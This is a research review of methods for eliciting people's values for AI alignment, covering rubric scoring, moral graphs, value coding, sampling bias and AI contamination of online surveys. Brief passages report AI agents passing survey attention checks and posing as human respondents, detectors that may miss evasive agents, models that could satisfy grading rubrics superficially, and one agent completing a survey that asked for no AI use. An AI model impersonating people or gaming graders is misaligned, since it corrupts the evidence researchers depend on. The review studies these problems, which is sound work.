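OpenAI then used language models to clean the data, removing comments that were not criteria ("Yes", "I like this") or were unclear, irrelevant or contradictory. One request counted as contradictory was to "be neutral and take a position on one side". Its writer may have wanted a fair summary followed by an opinion, which would be coherent, but nobody could ask them to clarify. After cleaning, 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria remained, an average of 15.4 criteria per prompt.

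To score a reply, Hitzig and colleagues add up the contributions of all the criteria it satisfies, where

contribution = mean rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

They divide the total by the highest possible score. The fourth root gives more weight to criteria that more people rated, but the weight grows slowly as the number of raters increases. Here is an invented rubric with three criteria.

| Criterion | Mean rating | Raters | Contribution |
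|---|---|---|---|
| Cites evidence | +6 | 16 | 12 |
| Explains the history of the idea | +10 | 1 | 10 |
| Takes one side | −4 | 16 | −8 |

The best possible reply cites evidence, explains the history and takes no side, and it scores 22 points. A reply that only cites evidence scores 12/22, or 55%. If it also takes a side, its score falls to 4/22, or 18%.

A single enthusiast's criterion thus counts nearly as much as one that sixteen people rated fairly highly. People presumably write down what they care about most, so they will tend to rate their own criteria highly, whereas the sixteen had to rate whatever the researchers gave them. The fourth root only partly corrects for this.

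The mean also hides disagreement. A mean of −4 could come from sixteen people who all mildly dislike one-sided replies, or from twelve who rated them −8 and four who rated them +8. The individual ratings, which OpenAI released, show the difference, but a model trained only on the mean could not learn it.

Repetition has a larger effect. If sixteen people rate one shared criterion at +6, it contributes 12. If each of them instead writes the same idea in different words and rates it +6, the sixteen criteria contribute 96. The published data still contains some repetition. For a prompt about whether universal basic income would help the US economy, at least four of the thirteen criteria are versions of a request for evidence or examples from places that have tried it.

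### What the four-item version leaves out

Hitzig and colleagues call this complete set CoVal-full. To make a shorter version, CoVal-core, they used a language model and human reviewers to rewrite every criterion as something a reply should do, merge duplicates, and keep up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. About 95% of prompts ended up with four. A reply's score is the share of these criteria it satisfies, so a criterion that people rated 9 on average counts the same as one they rated 4.

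Requiring compatibility removes some of the conflicts between values that the study set out to record. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants gave positive average ratings both to stating a clear moral objection and to keeping a neutral tone. The short version omits both and asks the model to warn of legal risks, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of women in leadership and not encourage job advertisements aimed at men. A developer reading only this version would not learn that people had views about whether a chatbot should express disapproval. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant perspectives among their participants.

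The compatibility filter is also fallible. In another prompt, a parent wants help talking to a child about the family's "beliefs on being gay". The short rubric calls for both a neutral tone that avoids personal opinions and an affirmation that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones, which many parents would regard as an opinion.

A person or an automated grader must then decide whether a reply meets each criterion. In OpenAI's published example, GPT-5-Chat gets the point for affirming the legitimacy of same-sex relationships. Its reply recommends kindness and respect and offers a script with a blank for the family's own belief, but it never states that same-sex and opposite-sex relationships are morally equal. Because the criterion is public, people can at least see this grading error and dispute it.

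### How well the scores predict preferences

To validate the scores, OpenAI recruited 982 people, 685 from the original study and 297 new. They ranked new sets of replies to 140 of the prompts. Each set had three replies: the crowd's original favourite, a version that a language model had rewritten to satisfy more of the rubric, and a version the model had rewritten only to be clearer and more helpful.

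When two replies had different scores, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking more often, on 75% of pairs with the full rubrics and 76% with the short ones. Chance would give 50% in both cases. Individuals are naturally harder to predict, because if 65% of people prefer one reply, a score that always identifies the majority's favourite will still be wrong about the other 35%. Large differences in score predicted preferences much more reliably than small ones, which barely predicted them.

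These results are weaker as evidence about values. All three replies were versions of one popular answer, so the test mostly shows that the scores can distinguish better versions from worse ones. The original replies were generated to represent different opinions about the ideal answer. On those, the scores matched the crowd's ranking on only 61% of pairs with the full rubrics and 58% with the short ones, even though the same people had written the criteria after reading the replies. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the two sets of figures are hard to compare, but the original replies differed more in score, which should have made them easier to rank. The rubrics seem to capture what people like in a reply better than which of several viewpoints people want it to take.

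Training models to maximize the score would carry further risks. A reply that met all fifteen or so criteria, where that is possible, would often be far too long, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that models could learn to satisfy the criteria superficially. They recommend using the rubrics mainly for diagnosis. For example, when they scored five models from the GPT-5 family, an internal version that complied more often with harmful requests scored lowest.

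### Which comments changed the Model Spec

OpenAI drew on the rankings, explanations and criteria when it proposed changes to the Model Spec, concentrating on preferences that participants shared and leaving their disagreements for later research. It also separated clarifications, where people wanted something the existing principles already implied, from changes to the principles. OpenAI was less likely to change rules that stood higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy of instructions.

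Two automated procedures produced largely overlapping proposals, although one gave a reasoning model large batches of conversations and the other gave it one conversation at a time. A human researcher noticed things that both missed. From one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI concedes that this kind of reading will not scale to many more participants.

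Comments on individual prompts also left out considerations that OpenAI thought relevant. A participant might see no harm in a chatbot writing one tailored political message, but the study did not ask about a million of them. OpenAI says the study was not designed to reveal risks such as targeted political persuasion at scale, and that more consequential changes need further deliberation and expert advice. This is a reasonable objection to using the answers directly. It also means that participants who objected to the Model Spec's limits on political content, one of the areas where the gaps clustered, were answering a question that OpenAI did not consider decisive.

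### Building a map of values

In Moral Graph Elicitation, Klingefjord and colleagues use interviews to find the values behind people's first answers. A participant chooses one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot: a Christian girl asks what to do about a possible abortion, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the rioters of January 6 used. An interviewer built on GPT-4 then asks the participant what a chatbot should consider when it responds.

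Many participants begin with a slogan or a rule. The interviewer asks what good the rule protects, when the participant has lived by it, or what someone they admire would pay attention to in such a choice. It continues until it can list several things the participant attends to for their own sake, then writes these on a value card with a title and a short summary, which the participant can edit. In the trial, 97% of participants arrived at a card.

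The cards are much more specific than single words. Klingefjord and colleagues show three that could all be called honesty. The first is about attending to the limits of the evidence and changing one's mind when it changes. The second is about looking for precise wording and for openings where the other person can respond. The third is about speaking from the heart, and includes noticing bodily sensations that show whether one's words feel true. A developer can see what a chatbot following the first card would do, but it is much less clear what a chatbot should do with the third. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that the best values for a person and for a language model may differ.

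GPT-4 then groups cards that describe related values and writes short stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another. The researchers prompt it to make the move look like a plausible gain in wisdom, where the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it with something else. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser, or answers "not sure". If a majority says yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one and record the context in which it applies, such as advising someone in distress. The cards and arrows form the moral graph.

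Klingefjord and colleagues find the leading values for a context with PageRank, the algorithm that Google originally used to rank web pages by the links between them. Suppose one person judges value A wiser than value B, and another judges value D wiser than A. PageRank passes some of A's support on to D, even though the first person never considered D. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone to name the best person they know and then following the chain of referrals.

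They tried the process on 500 Americans, chosen to match the population in age, sex and political affiliation. Participants took a median of 15 minutes and produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows. The process represented them well, according to 89.1% of participants. The researchers also showed people their own value placed between one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% thought the position fair. The arrows contained only one small cycle, in which following the judgements about which value is wiser leads back to the starting value.

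The trial also offers some evidence that relevant experience can influence the result without anyone appointing experts. In 60 conversations, participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The value they expressed most often, in 22% of these conversations, was "Informed Autonomy". As the researchers added more participants' judgements, this value rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a simple vote count. This is encouraging, but it concerns one value from about thirteen conversations on one topic.

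When participants chose which values were wise to apply to their question, they accepted 38.2% of the cards from that question and 38.3% of those from the other two. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards generalise. It could equally mean that the cards were agreeable enough to suit almost any question, which would make them poor guides to a particular one. The software had also selected cards that resembled the participant's own value, so those from other questions had already been screened for relevance.

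The most serious objection is that GPT-4 contributes so much. It conducts the interview, drafts the card, groups the values and writes a story designed to make one of them look wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues list this bias as a limitation and call for more work on how far a convincing story can sway people. Researchers could test this by showing half the participants a story in which the person moves in the opposite direction. If those participants also said the person had become wiser, their votes would measure the quality of the story.

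The interview may also produce some of the agreement by leaving out participants' beliefs about the issue itself. Klingefjord and colleagues treat a statement such as "Abortion is murder" as a slogan and look for the personal value beneath it. A participant who starts with that statement might finish with a card about helping the girl to find people with more life experience. He may well value this, and participants whose first answers were ideological were no less likely than others to say that their values expressed what they cared about. But he presumably also believes that a fetus has a right to life, and that belief divides him from other participants more than his respect for experience does. The graph can show that the two sides share many values without showing that they agree about abortion. Klingefjord and colleagues recognise that some conflicts have no balancing value, and suggest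 voting or separate models for these.

### Fixed lists and lists drawn from the text

Coding is cheaper than interviewing because it works on text that people have already written. The researcher first needs a list of categories. This can be a general list, such as the ten values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed, which include security, tradition and self-direction. A fixed list makes studies comparable and saves time, but its categories may not match what people are talking about. For example, someone who wants her town to generate its own electricity might be expressing security, self-direction or both.

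Axies, a method introduced in 2021, builds a list of values from the text itself. Its developers applied it to comments in which Dutch citizens explained their choices in two policy surveys, one about lifting Covid restrictions (59,461 comments) and one about local energy policy (3,221). Three people worked separately on each set. Software showed them one comment at a time, each as different as possible from those they had already seen, and they named the values they found until new comments stopped changing their lists. This took a little over an hour. The three then spent about two hours merging their lists, starting with the most similar pairs of values.

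A second group of three repeated the exercise and got similar but not identical results. One Covid list had "economic prosperity" where the other had "economic security". One energy list had "fairness", which the other split between "equal opportunities" and "regional benefits". The developers point out that every value in one list overlapped with at least one in the other, but two values counted as overlapping if coders placed even a single comment under both.

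They then asked 72 online workers to code samples of 100 comments from each survey, using either the new lists or Schwartz's. Workers found values from the new lists more often and agreed more about where they applied. With Schwartz's list, average agreement was poor after correcting for chance, and only two of the ten values reached at least fair agreement. Many of the new values did, and a few reached substantial agreement. The comparison somewhat favours the new lists because they came from the same surveys as the comments, though they were made to fit those surveys. Having a different list for each survey also makes values hard to compare across the two, and workers found the energy list less clear than Schwartz's.

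Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, used language models to do something similar on a larger scale. They drew on Reddit posts in which people describe a personal conflict, such as refusing to pay for a brother's graduate school, and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. The commenters are volunteers judging real cases, and most give a reason for their verdict. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell each story in neutral terms, then kept only those it did not identify as coming from the forum, so that the models they tested could not simply recall the discussion. The resulting Moral Dilemma Dataset contains 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgements.

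One language model extracted values from the reasons people and other models had given. It produced 3,783 different expressions, many tied to a single story, such as the "emotional well-being of Michael". Software grouped these into 73 poorly separated clusters, which scored 0.09 on a scale where 0 means overlapping groups and 1 means clearly separate ones. GPT-4o-mini then named the clusters and moved expressions between them, and five people corrected the result. Four of the five arrived at the same 60 values.

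That agreement supports the way the expressions were grouped, but it doesn't show that the first model found the right values in the comments. People could check that only by reading the comments themselves. Shortening "emotional well-being of Michael" to "well-being" also hides whose well-being the commenter had in mind, which is usually what people disagree about in a family quarrel.

Russo and colleagues used the dataset to compare people with ten language models, all of which have since been superseded. For each dilemma, they measured the gap between the share of people who judged the behaviour acceptable and the share of a model's answers that did. The gap averaged 25 percentage points for the best individual models and 22 for a panel of models. The models matched people well when people largely agreed. When people were evenly divided, the gap grew to about 34 points for the GPT models,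 which often gave the same verdict on a dilemma nearly every time.

The models also drew on fewer values. Their ten most frequent values made up 81.6% of their value mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. The two lists shared nine values, but autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. The contrast was smaller within single dilemmas, where people scored 0.57 and models 0.46 on Russo and colleagues' measure of variety, which runs from 0 to 1. If 1 stands for equal use of all 60 values, these scores correspond to roughly ten and seven equally common values per dilemma, respectively.

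Some of this difference may come from wording, since dozens of strangers will describe the same concern in dozens of ways, and an automated coder may spread their words over more categories than it does a model's stock phrases. Still, there is some evidence that the labels carry real information. Russo and colleagues sampled sets of values in proportion to how often people had mentioned them for a given topic, and told the models to reason from those. The gap fell from 22 points to 8, and on 300 new dilemmas from 24 to 11. This drop alone proves little, because simply making the answers more varied would bring a model closer to a divided public. But the same method brought no improvement with a standard list of six broad moral categories, which suggests that the finer labels preserved information the broad ones had lost.

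### When one label covers several meanings

Even 60 categories may be too few if people use the same word for different things. Researchers can use PRISM, a dataset from late 2023, to see how often this happens. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) explains that PRISM participants described in their own words what they wanted an AI system to do, and rated the importance of eight qualities from 0 to 100, including whether a model "produces factual and informative responses".

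*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses 1,500 of the written answers, from people in 75 countries. Truthfulness was by far the most common request, at 49%, and most other values came up in fewer than a quarter of the answers. But people meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinions, and some wanted the model to include unpopular views. On a question where most experts hold one position and a vocal minority another, no single reply will satisfy all of them. A rating of 90 out of 100 for factual responses would not show these differences.

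The 49% also depends on how finely the researchers divided the answers. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of models tailored to individual users, sorts preferences into separate clusters for factually true statements, candour as a character trait, and admitting uncertainty. A coder using these categories might find no value that came close to 49%. Someone deciding whether to invest in factual accuracy at all can use the broad category, while someone writing a rule about contested science needs the narrow ones.

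Labels also lose the conditions people attach to their preferences. Many people distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do if a user asks. "Keep your opinions to yourself unless I ask for them" is a consistent wish, but a coder could file it under neutrality, openness or both, and it would then look ambivalent or contradictory.

### Asking people to check the coding

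The people who wrote a text seem well placed to say whether a researcher or a language model has understood it. Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tested how this works in *AI and My Values*. They recruited twenty people in their twenties through personal and professional networks. For about a month, participants chatted about work, friends and hobbies with Day, a chatbot built on Claude Sonnet 4, sending an average of 159 messages each. Day's instructions didn't mention values. Participants also completed a 57-item questionnaire covering 19 values from a later version of Schwartz's theory. A language model then answered the same questionnaire on each person's behalf, using only their conversations with Day.

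The model gave exactly the person's own answer 30.1% of the time and came within one point, on a six-point scale, 63.6% of the time. The second figure is less impressive because two people answering at random would come within one point 44% of the time. For freedom of thought, the model came within one point in 74.6% of cases, but its agreement was almost zero after allowing for chance. This can happen when nearly everyone gives similar answers, because a model can then come close without distinguishing between individuals. Agreement beyond chance was highest for humility (0.48) and achievement (0.41), on a scale where 1 is perfect.

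When a participant hadn't mentioned a value, the model often scored it as unimportant to him. One participant had rated the security of his country 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2 because the subject had never come up. The model also gave too much weight to small details, and took a participant's mention of a cheap kebab as evidence that he didn't care about wealth. The same errors can occur in any coding of short justifications.

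Participants then compared charts of their values without knowing which came from the questionnaire and which from the model. Fifteen of the 20 thought the questionnaire's chart represented them better, and five preferred the model's. Of those five, one realised that she had misread several questions, and another said that she tended to choose answers in the middle of the scale. A person's questionnaire answers are therefore an imperfect standard for judging the model.

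Some participants moved towards the model's view after reading its explanations. The participant who had rated national security 5 read the model's comment that he didn't think about it and began to agree, saying "I just don't think about it." He may have learned something about himself, or he may have given up a view he held because the explanation was fluent. Another participant accepted the model's low score for caring about nature because she did little to protect it, though she still said she cared about it a lot. Yun and colleagues consider this kind of persuasion a risk and state that their participants' approval does not verify that the model was right.

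Approval also needs a baseline. In another part of the study, participants rated answers that a model had written in their name, on a scale from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Answers based on their conversations averaged between 4.8 and 5.0 across question types. Answers based on randomly generated values averaged between 3.4 and 3.7, and some participants said these were general enough to fit almost anyone. In Moral Graph Elicitation, 89.1% of people felt well represented. They had been able to edit their own cards, which should make their approval more meaningful, but it would be easier to interpret if some of them had also rated a stranger's card.

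A researcher who wants participants to check how their words were coded can show each person two or three codings of the same comment, including one that belongs to someone else, and ask which fits best before revealing any explanation. She should also ask what is missing, because people who see only a label can easily agree with it and forget the rest of what they wrote.

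## Who the online workers are, and whether they wrote the answers

Suppose 1,000 online workers say that a chatbot should never express moral disapproval, and a company adopts the rule because it is "what people want". The company is assuming that the workers resemble the people whose values it claims to follow. It is also assuming that the answers are the workers' own, although a chatbot may have written some of them and some workers may have lied about who they are. Either assumption can be false even if the other is true. Recruiting more pensioners doesn't stop workers from pasting in chatbot answers, and workers who write their own answers may still be mostly graduates in their twenties.

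### Why a bigger sample does not remove bias

A convenience sample consists of whoever is easiest to reach, such as the first 300 workers to accept a task or the millions of people who visited the Moral Machine's website. In a quota sample, the researcher sets the number of places for each group, for example 150 men and 150 women, and fills them with whoever turns up. Strictly speaking, a nationally representative sample gives everyone in the country a known chance of selection, but in AI research the phrase usually means only that the respondents match the census on a few traits.

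A larger sample reduces random error but not bias, the error that comes from who joins. Suppose the public divides evenly on whether a chatbot should express moral disapproval, but opponents are one and a half times as likely as supporters to sign up for online work. Supporters then make up 1 / (1 + 1.5), or 40%, of the workers. If a survey of 50 workers finds 40% support, the usual margin of error gives a range of about 26% to 54%, which includes the public's actual 50%. With 5,000 workers and the same result, the range narrows to about 39% to 41% and no longer includes it.

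Quotas remove only the bias that comes from the traits they cover. If people who dislike being lectured by a chatbot sign up more often only because they are younger, an age quota corrects for it. But perhaps people who are at ease with chatbots sign up more often at every age, and also dislike being lectured by one. Then a sample could match the census on age and still overstate how many people dislike being lectured.

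### What three studies found when they varied who was asked

Three studies took unusual care in choosing whom to ask. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*) had people talk live with 21 language models. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025) surveyed people about chatbot replies, then separately hired annotators to build the Community Alignment dataset. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*) tuned models on the ratings of different social groups.

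| Study | People | Source | Traits matched or balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 1,500 | Prolific | Age, ethnicity and gender in the UK and US; elsewhere, quotas by region |
| Zhang and colleagues, survey | 15,000 | YouGov, in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | Age, gender, education, region and, in the US, race |
| Zhang and colleagues, dataset | 3,196 | A data-labelling platform, same countries | Age, gender and ethnicity, for about 1,100 people in the US, India and Brazil |
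| Ali and colleagues | 1,095 | Prolific, in the US and Germany | Aimed for balance on gender, politics, age, ethnicity and country |

These studies use the word "representative" differently. Kirk and colleagues use it for their British and American samples, although these still differed somewhat from recent census data. Zhang and colleagues matched part of their dataset on the same three traits but call it only "balanced", and reserve "representative" for the YouGov survey. PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries but lived in 38. They all spoke English, and the sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people, so although it is broad, it can't be used to infer world opinion.

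In PRISM, participants' preferences among models varied by region. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than it did overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. Rankings also differed noticeably between random groups of 100 people, so some of the regional variation may be due to chance.

Kirk and colleagues used these ratings to simulate, without training any models, what would happen if a small group chose one model for everybody. They drew random groups of 10 to 100 people from the British and American samples, as well as groups of 100 containing only men, only white people or only people aged 45 and over. They used each group's ratings to pick a model, then checked how everyone else had rated it. Smaller groups more often picked a model that the population liked less, and in the American data, groups of men chose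 worse for the population than mixed groups did. Groups of white Americans chose better than mixed groups for the population on average but worse for people who were not white, so a company that tracked only average satisfaction would have counted the all-white panel as an improvement. No model could have pleased everyone, since even the most popular one was an American participant's first choice among four only 45% of the time, compared with 25% if participants had been indifferent between them.

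For the YouGov survey, Zhang and colleagues had language models generate replies to everyday requests, then selected replies that differed in the values behind them. For example, when the request was for ideas for redecorating a living room, one reply stressed personal style and another stressed practicality and durability. The replies varied along two dimensions that political scientists use to compare cultures: secular against traditional values, and self-expression against economic and physical security. Each participant saw 20 requests and chose one of four replies to each. People in every country were spread across all four combinations of values, with most near the middle, whereas almost all of the 21 language models, when writing in English, gave secular, self-expressive replies. Only 41% of participants scored within the range that the models covered.

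That 41% probably exaggerates the contrast. About 14 of a participant's 20 requests concerned these two dimensions, or seven each if they were equally common. Someone who picked at random among the researchers' three selected replies would often score 0.15 away from the middle on a scale from 0 to 1, so part of the spread among people could be inconsistency of the kind that the kidney studies measured. Each model's score is steadier because it averages over all the requests. Noise cannot explain why the models leaned the same way, though, and that lean affects what researchers can learn from a survey. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four replies from a model in the ordinary way, 60% to 80% of the sets contained no traditional reply or none that emphasised security. Even in a carefully recruited sample, a devout participant comparing four secular replies cannot show that she wanted something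 else.

To measure the effect on training, the researchers used GPT-4o to simulate annotators who always preferred one kind of value. Models tuned on choices between ordinary replies barely changed. With one common method, a small Llama model trained to favour traditional values beat its original version in 49% of comparisons, and in 56% when the training replies came from 21 different models. The figure was 81% when a single model was told to write four replies representing diverse values. GPT-4o also judged the results, so these figures measure how well the tuned models matched GPT-4o's idea of traditional values rather than the judgment of people who hold those values.

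Ali and colleagues tested how real people's identities affected their ratings of replies to prompts about gender, written by a model without safety filters. Each participant rated five replies for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. After the researchers adjusted for other traits, men rated replies as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a statistical model of ordered ratings, so they are probably differences in odds. On that reading, if half of the women placed a reply above some point on the toxicity scale, about 45% of the men would.

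The small differences between groups' ratings led to small differences between the models tuned on them. Emotional awareness was about 5 percentage points higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and higher by about the same amount with White participants' ratings than with Black participants'. Toxicity was about 3.5 points lower with women's ratings than with men's. In each case the model tuned on the more critical group's ratings scored better, perhaps because that group marked more replies as bad and so gave the model more to learn from. GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, and it agreed with human experts 85% of the time. A Black participant who had found the original replies considerate might not have seen an improvement.

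How the researchers handled disagreement mattered more than whose ratings they used. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their measure, averaging the ratings reduced it by 0.229, and taking the majority's rating reduced it by only 0.158. Using only replies on which all raters agreed reduced it by 0.039, but this left very little data because raters agreed exactly on about 15% of replies. The difference between keeping all ratings and taking the majority's (0.084) was more than twice the difference between using women's ratings and using men's (0.035).

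Members of the same group also disagreed a great deal about toxicity, with agreement within each group ranging from 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Balancing a sample on gender or politics is worth doing because it prevents a known distortion, but a worker's demographic profile is a poor guide to their answers. The study's sample underrepresented conservatives, older people and gender minorities.

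### What attention checks catch, and who gets past them

Researchers who doubted that an answer was the worker's own used to worry mainly about inattention. A typical attention check tells people to select "disagree" for the third statement in a list. It catches simple scripts and people who click at random, but not someone who spots the instruction and then hurries through the dilemmas. It also wrongly flags some careful people. Justin Sulik, a psychologist who studies online data, says in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* that attention easily lapses for a moment even when someone is trying hard.

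People who lie about who they are can also pass many checks. Leib Litman, a co-founder of the recruitment company CloudResearch, investigated Mechanical Turk accounts with a history of poor data. His team showed these workers pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, such as eggplant and brinjal, and 96% gave the Indian names. The team also held video interviews with workers whose answers had looked automated and found real people, often with little English, who were trying to earn money from surveys meant for Americans. A false location therefore also spoils the sample, because the answers come from humans outside the intended population.

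AI has made the checks on online workers much less useful. According to *How online studies must increase their defences against AI*, existing safeguards were designed to catch inattention and misunderstanding, but language models can follow complex instructions reliably. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, reported that an AI agent he built passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. He concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response came from a human.

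### How many answers involve AI

Westwood's result shows what an agent can do, but not how often people use one. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that he and others conflate three things: a person getting a chatbot's help with an answer, a person giving an agent a link to one survey, and agents that operate within a recruitment platform and take surveys by themselves. Operating within a platform is much harder, because platforms such as Prolific track each account's identity, devices and behaviour over time. They also complain that Westwood withheld his code, so others cannot test his claims. One of the letter's five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the letter in May 2026.

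Prolific staff led the largest direct search for AI agents. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes the first version of their study, in which a detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies but about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The later version, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, reports 11% to 16% for Mechanical Turk and at most 1% everywhere else. Even the flagged responses looked more like old-fashioned scripts than language models. In the team's trials, language models outperformed humans on most measures of quality. Differences between platforms in the quality of human answers were several times larger than any effect of AI.

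Prolific funded the study and built the detector. It also has a financial stake in the results. According to Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*, the company credits researchers with double the cost of any submission the detector flags as non-human. Westwood, who declined an invitation to join the project, told Retraction Watch that nobody can verify the results because Prolific has not given outsiders access to the detector. Westwood has also withheld the tool Prolific would need to check his claim. In an earlier pilot test, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and cleared all 124 completed by people. But the test used four commercial chatbots and one agent that Prolific made itself, so it is weak evidence of how well the detector would catch agents built to avoid detection.

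*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, by a different team, reports higher figures. Between 6% and 41% of respondents on seven platforms failed tests meant to expose AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Prolific had the lowest rate and Mechanical Turk had a rate of around 40%. If every agent fails the tests and 2.4% of honest online respondents also fail, a 6% failure rate implies that just under 4% of respondents are agents. The estimate would be lower if careless people fail more often online than in person, and higher if some agents pass.

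Chatbot help is more common than full automation, and estimates of it vary even more. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 Americans about privacy and drones in mid-2025 and recorded their keystrokes. They suspected participants of using AI if they copied a passage from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI. In the standard version of the survey, 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk met at least one of these criteria. The Prolific figure is four people out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 19%. The difference between the platforms is far too large to be chance. Two fifths of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together or were the same person.

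The best evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which observed chatbot use directly. The researchers obtained the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, then looked for conversations that took place during a study and helped to answer it. Workers had such help in 1.0% of 712,930 submissions, with no detectable rise between December 2022 and February 2026. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT this way at least once, 21 of them accounted for 64% of the cases.

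The 1% could be too low, because three quarters of these workers also used other chatbots, which the researchers could not see. It could also be too high, because these workers used ChatGPT more than Prolific workers in general. The 1% also covers studies of every kind, including those that ask only for clicks. ChatGPT helped with free-form answers in about 0.58% of all submissions. If, say, a fifth of submissions asked for such answers, ChatGPT would have helped with about 3% of that fifth, which is within the range consistent with Xu and Malkin's four people.

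The platform and the date matter a great deal for the studies of values described so far. Freedman and colleagues collected their kidney choices on Mechanical Turk before ChatGPT existed, so chatbots are not a worry, though impostors may be. A study that recruits from Mechanical Turk today needs strong evidence that its answers are genuine. Many researchers still use it. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of 155 researchers, 47% of those with relevant experience named it as a platform they used. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

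### Why written reasons are the most exposed

Choosing between two kidney patients takes one click, so a chatbot saves no effort. Explaining the choice may take a minute or two, and a chatbot can write a plausible paragraph for whichever patient the worker chose. Reported chatbot use approaches one third in text-heavy tasks, according to *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*. But Sehgal and colleagues found that 53% of assisted submissions included help with ratings, multiple-choice questions or other answers from a fixed range, and 55% included help with attitudes, evaluations or other personal responses.

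An answer can also be only partly the worker's own. A worker may choose the younger patient herself but let a chatbot supply the reason, in which case only the choice is good data. Or she may write her own reason and ask a chatbot to correct the English. Xu and Malkin cite interviews with 17 study participants who said they used language models mainly to polish their answers. A polished answer may still be usable for counting how many people mention fairness. It is less useful for studying what people mean by fairness, because the worker's own choice of words is the evidence.

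Chatbot text also reduces the variety of answers, which simple counts of themes or words can hide. When Xu and Malkin asked how drone operators should handle personal data, suspected chatbot answers had a median of four themes and 31 words, compared with one theme and 12 words for the others. But the suspected answers were more alike. Their average similarity was 0.54, on a measure where 1 means identical in meaning, compared with 0.35 for the others. The plain wish to have one's data deleted appeared in 11% of the suspected answers and 30% of the others.

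Comparing suspected chatbot users with the other participants is almost a comparison of two platforms, because 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk and 145 of the other 153 participants came from Prolific. Differences in opinion are especially hard to interpret. Suspected users were more comfortable with filming in private spaces, but 33% of them also failed a simple reading question, compared with 9% of the others, even though leading chatbots answered it correctly. They had probably clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves without much care, so comprehension checks can still catch people who use AI only for the written answers.

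Suppose 20% of people would mention fairness when explaining a choice, and chatbots always mention it. If chatbots write 8% of the justifications, the share mentioning fairness rises to 0.92 × 20 + 8, or about 26%. If they write 84%, it rises to 87%, and a minority concern looks like a universal value. The value lists that Russo and colleagues drew from people and models suggest that something like this would happen, since the models kept repeating a few values. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that survey respondents generated entirely by AI for the Pew Research Center made some responses look nearly universal and exaggerated the differences between demographic groups. A study of how conservatives and liberals judge chatbots could therefore find a gap created by AI agents posing as conservatives and liberals.

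Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, point out that an AI agent can write fluently about a shampoo it has never used. It can also justify an answer by appealing to an experience it never had, such as waiting with a relative for a transplant.

### Countermeasures and their side effects

The simplest countermeasure is to ask people not to use AI. When Xu and Malkin had Prolific participants agree not to, suspected use fell from four people in 50 to none, though the drop could be due to chance. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites an experiment in which up to 24% of workers used a chatbot despite being asked not to. The request may also deter some AI agents. When Xu and Malkin gave the survey with this request to three commercial browser agents in February 2026, Google's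 and Anthropic's refused it every time, while Perplexity's completed it in 7 of 30 attempts.

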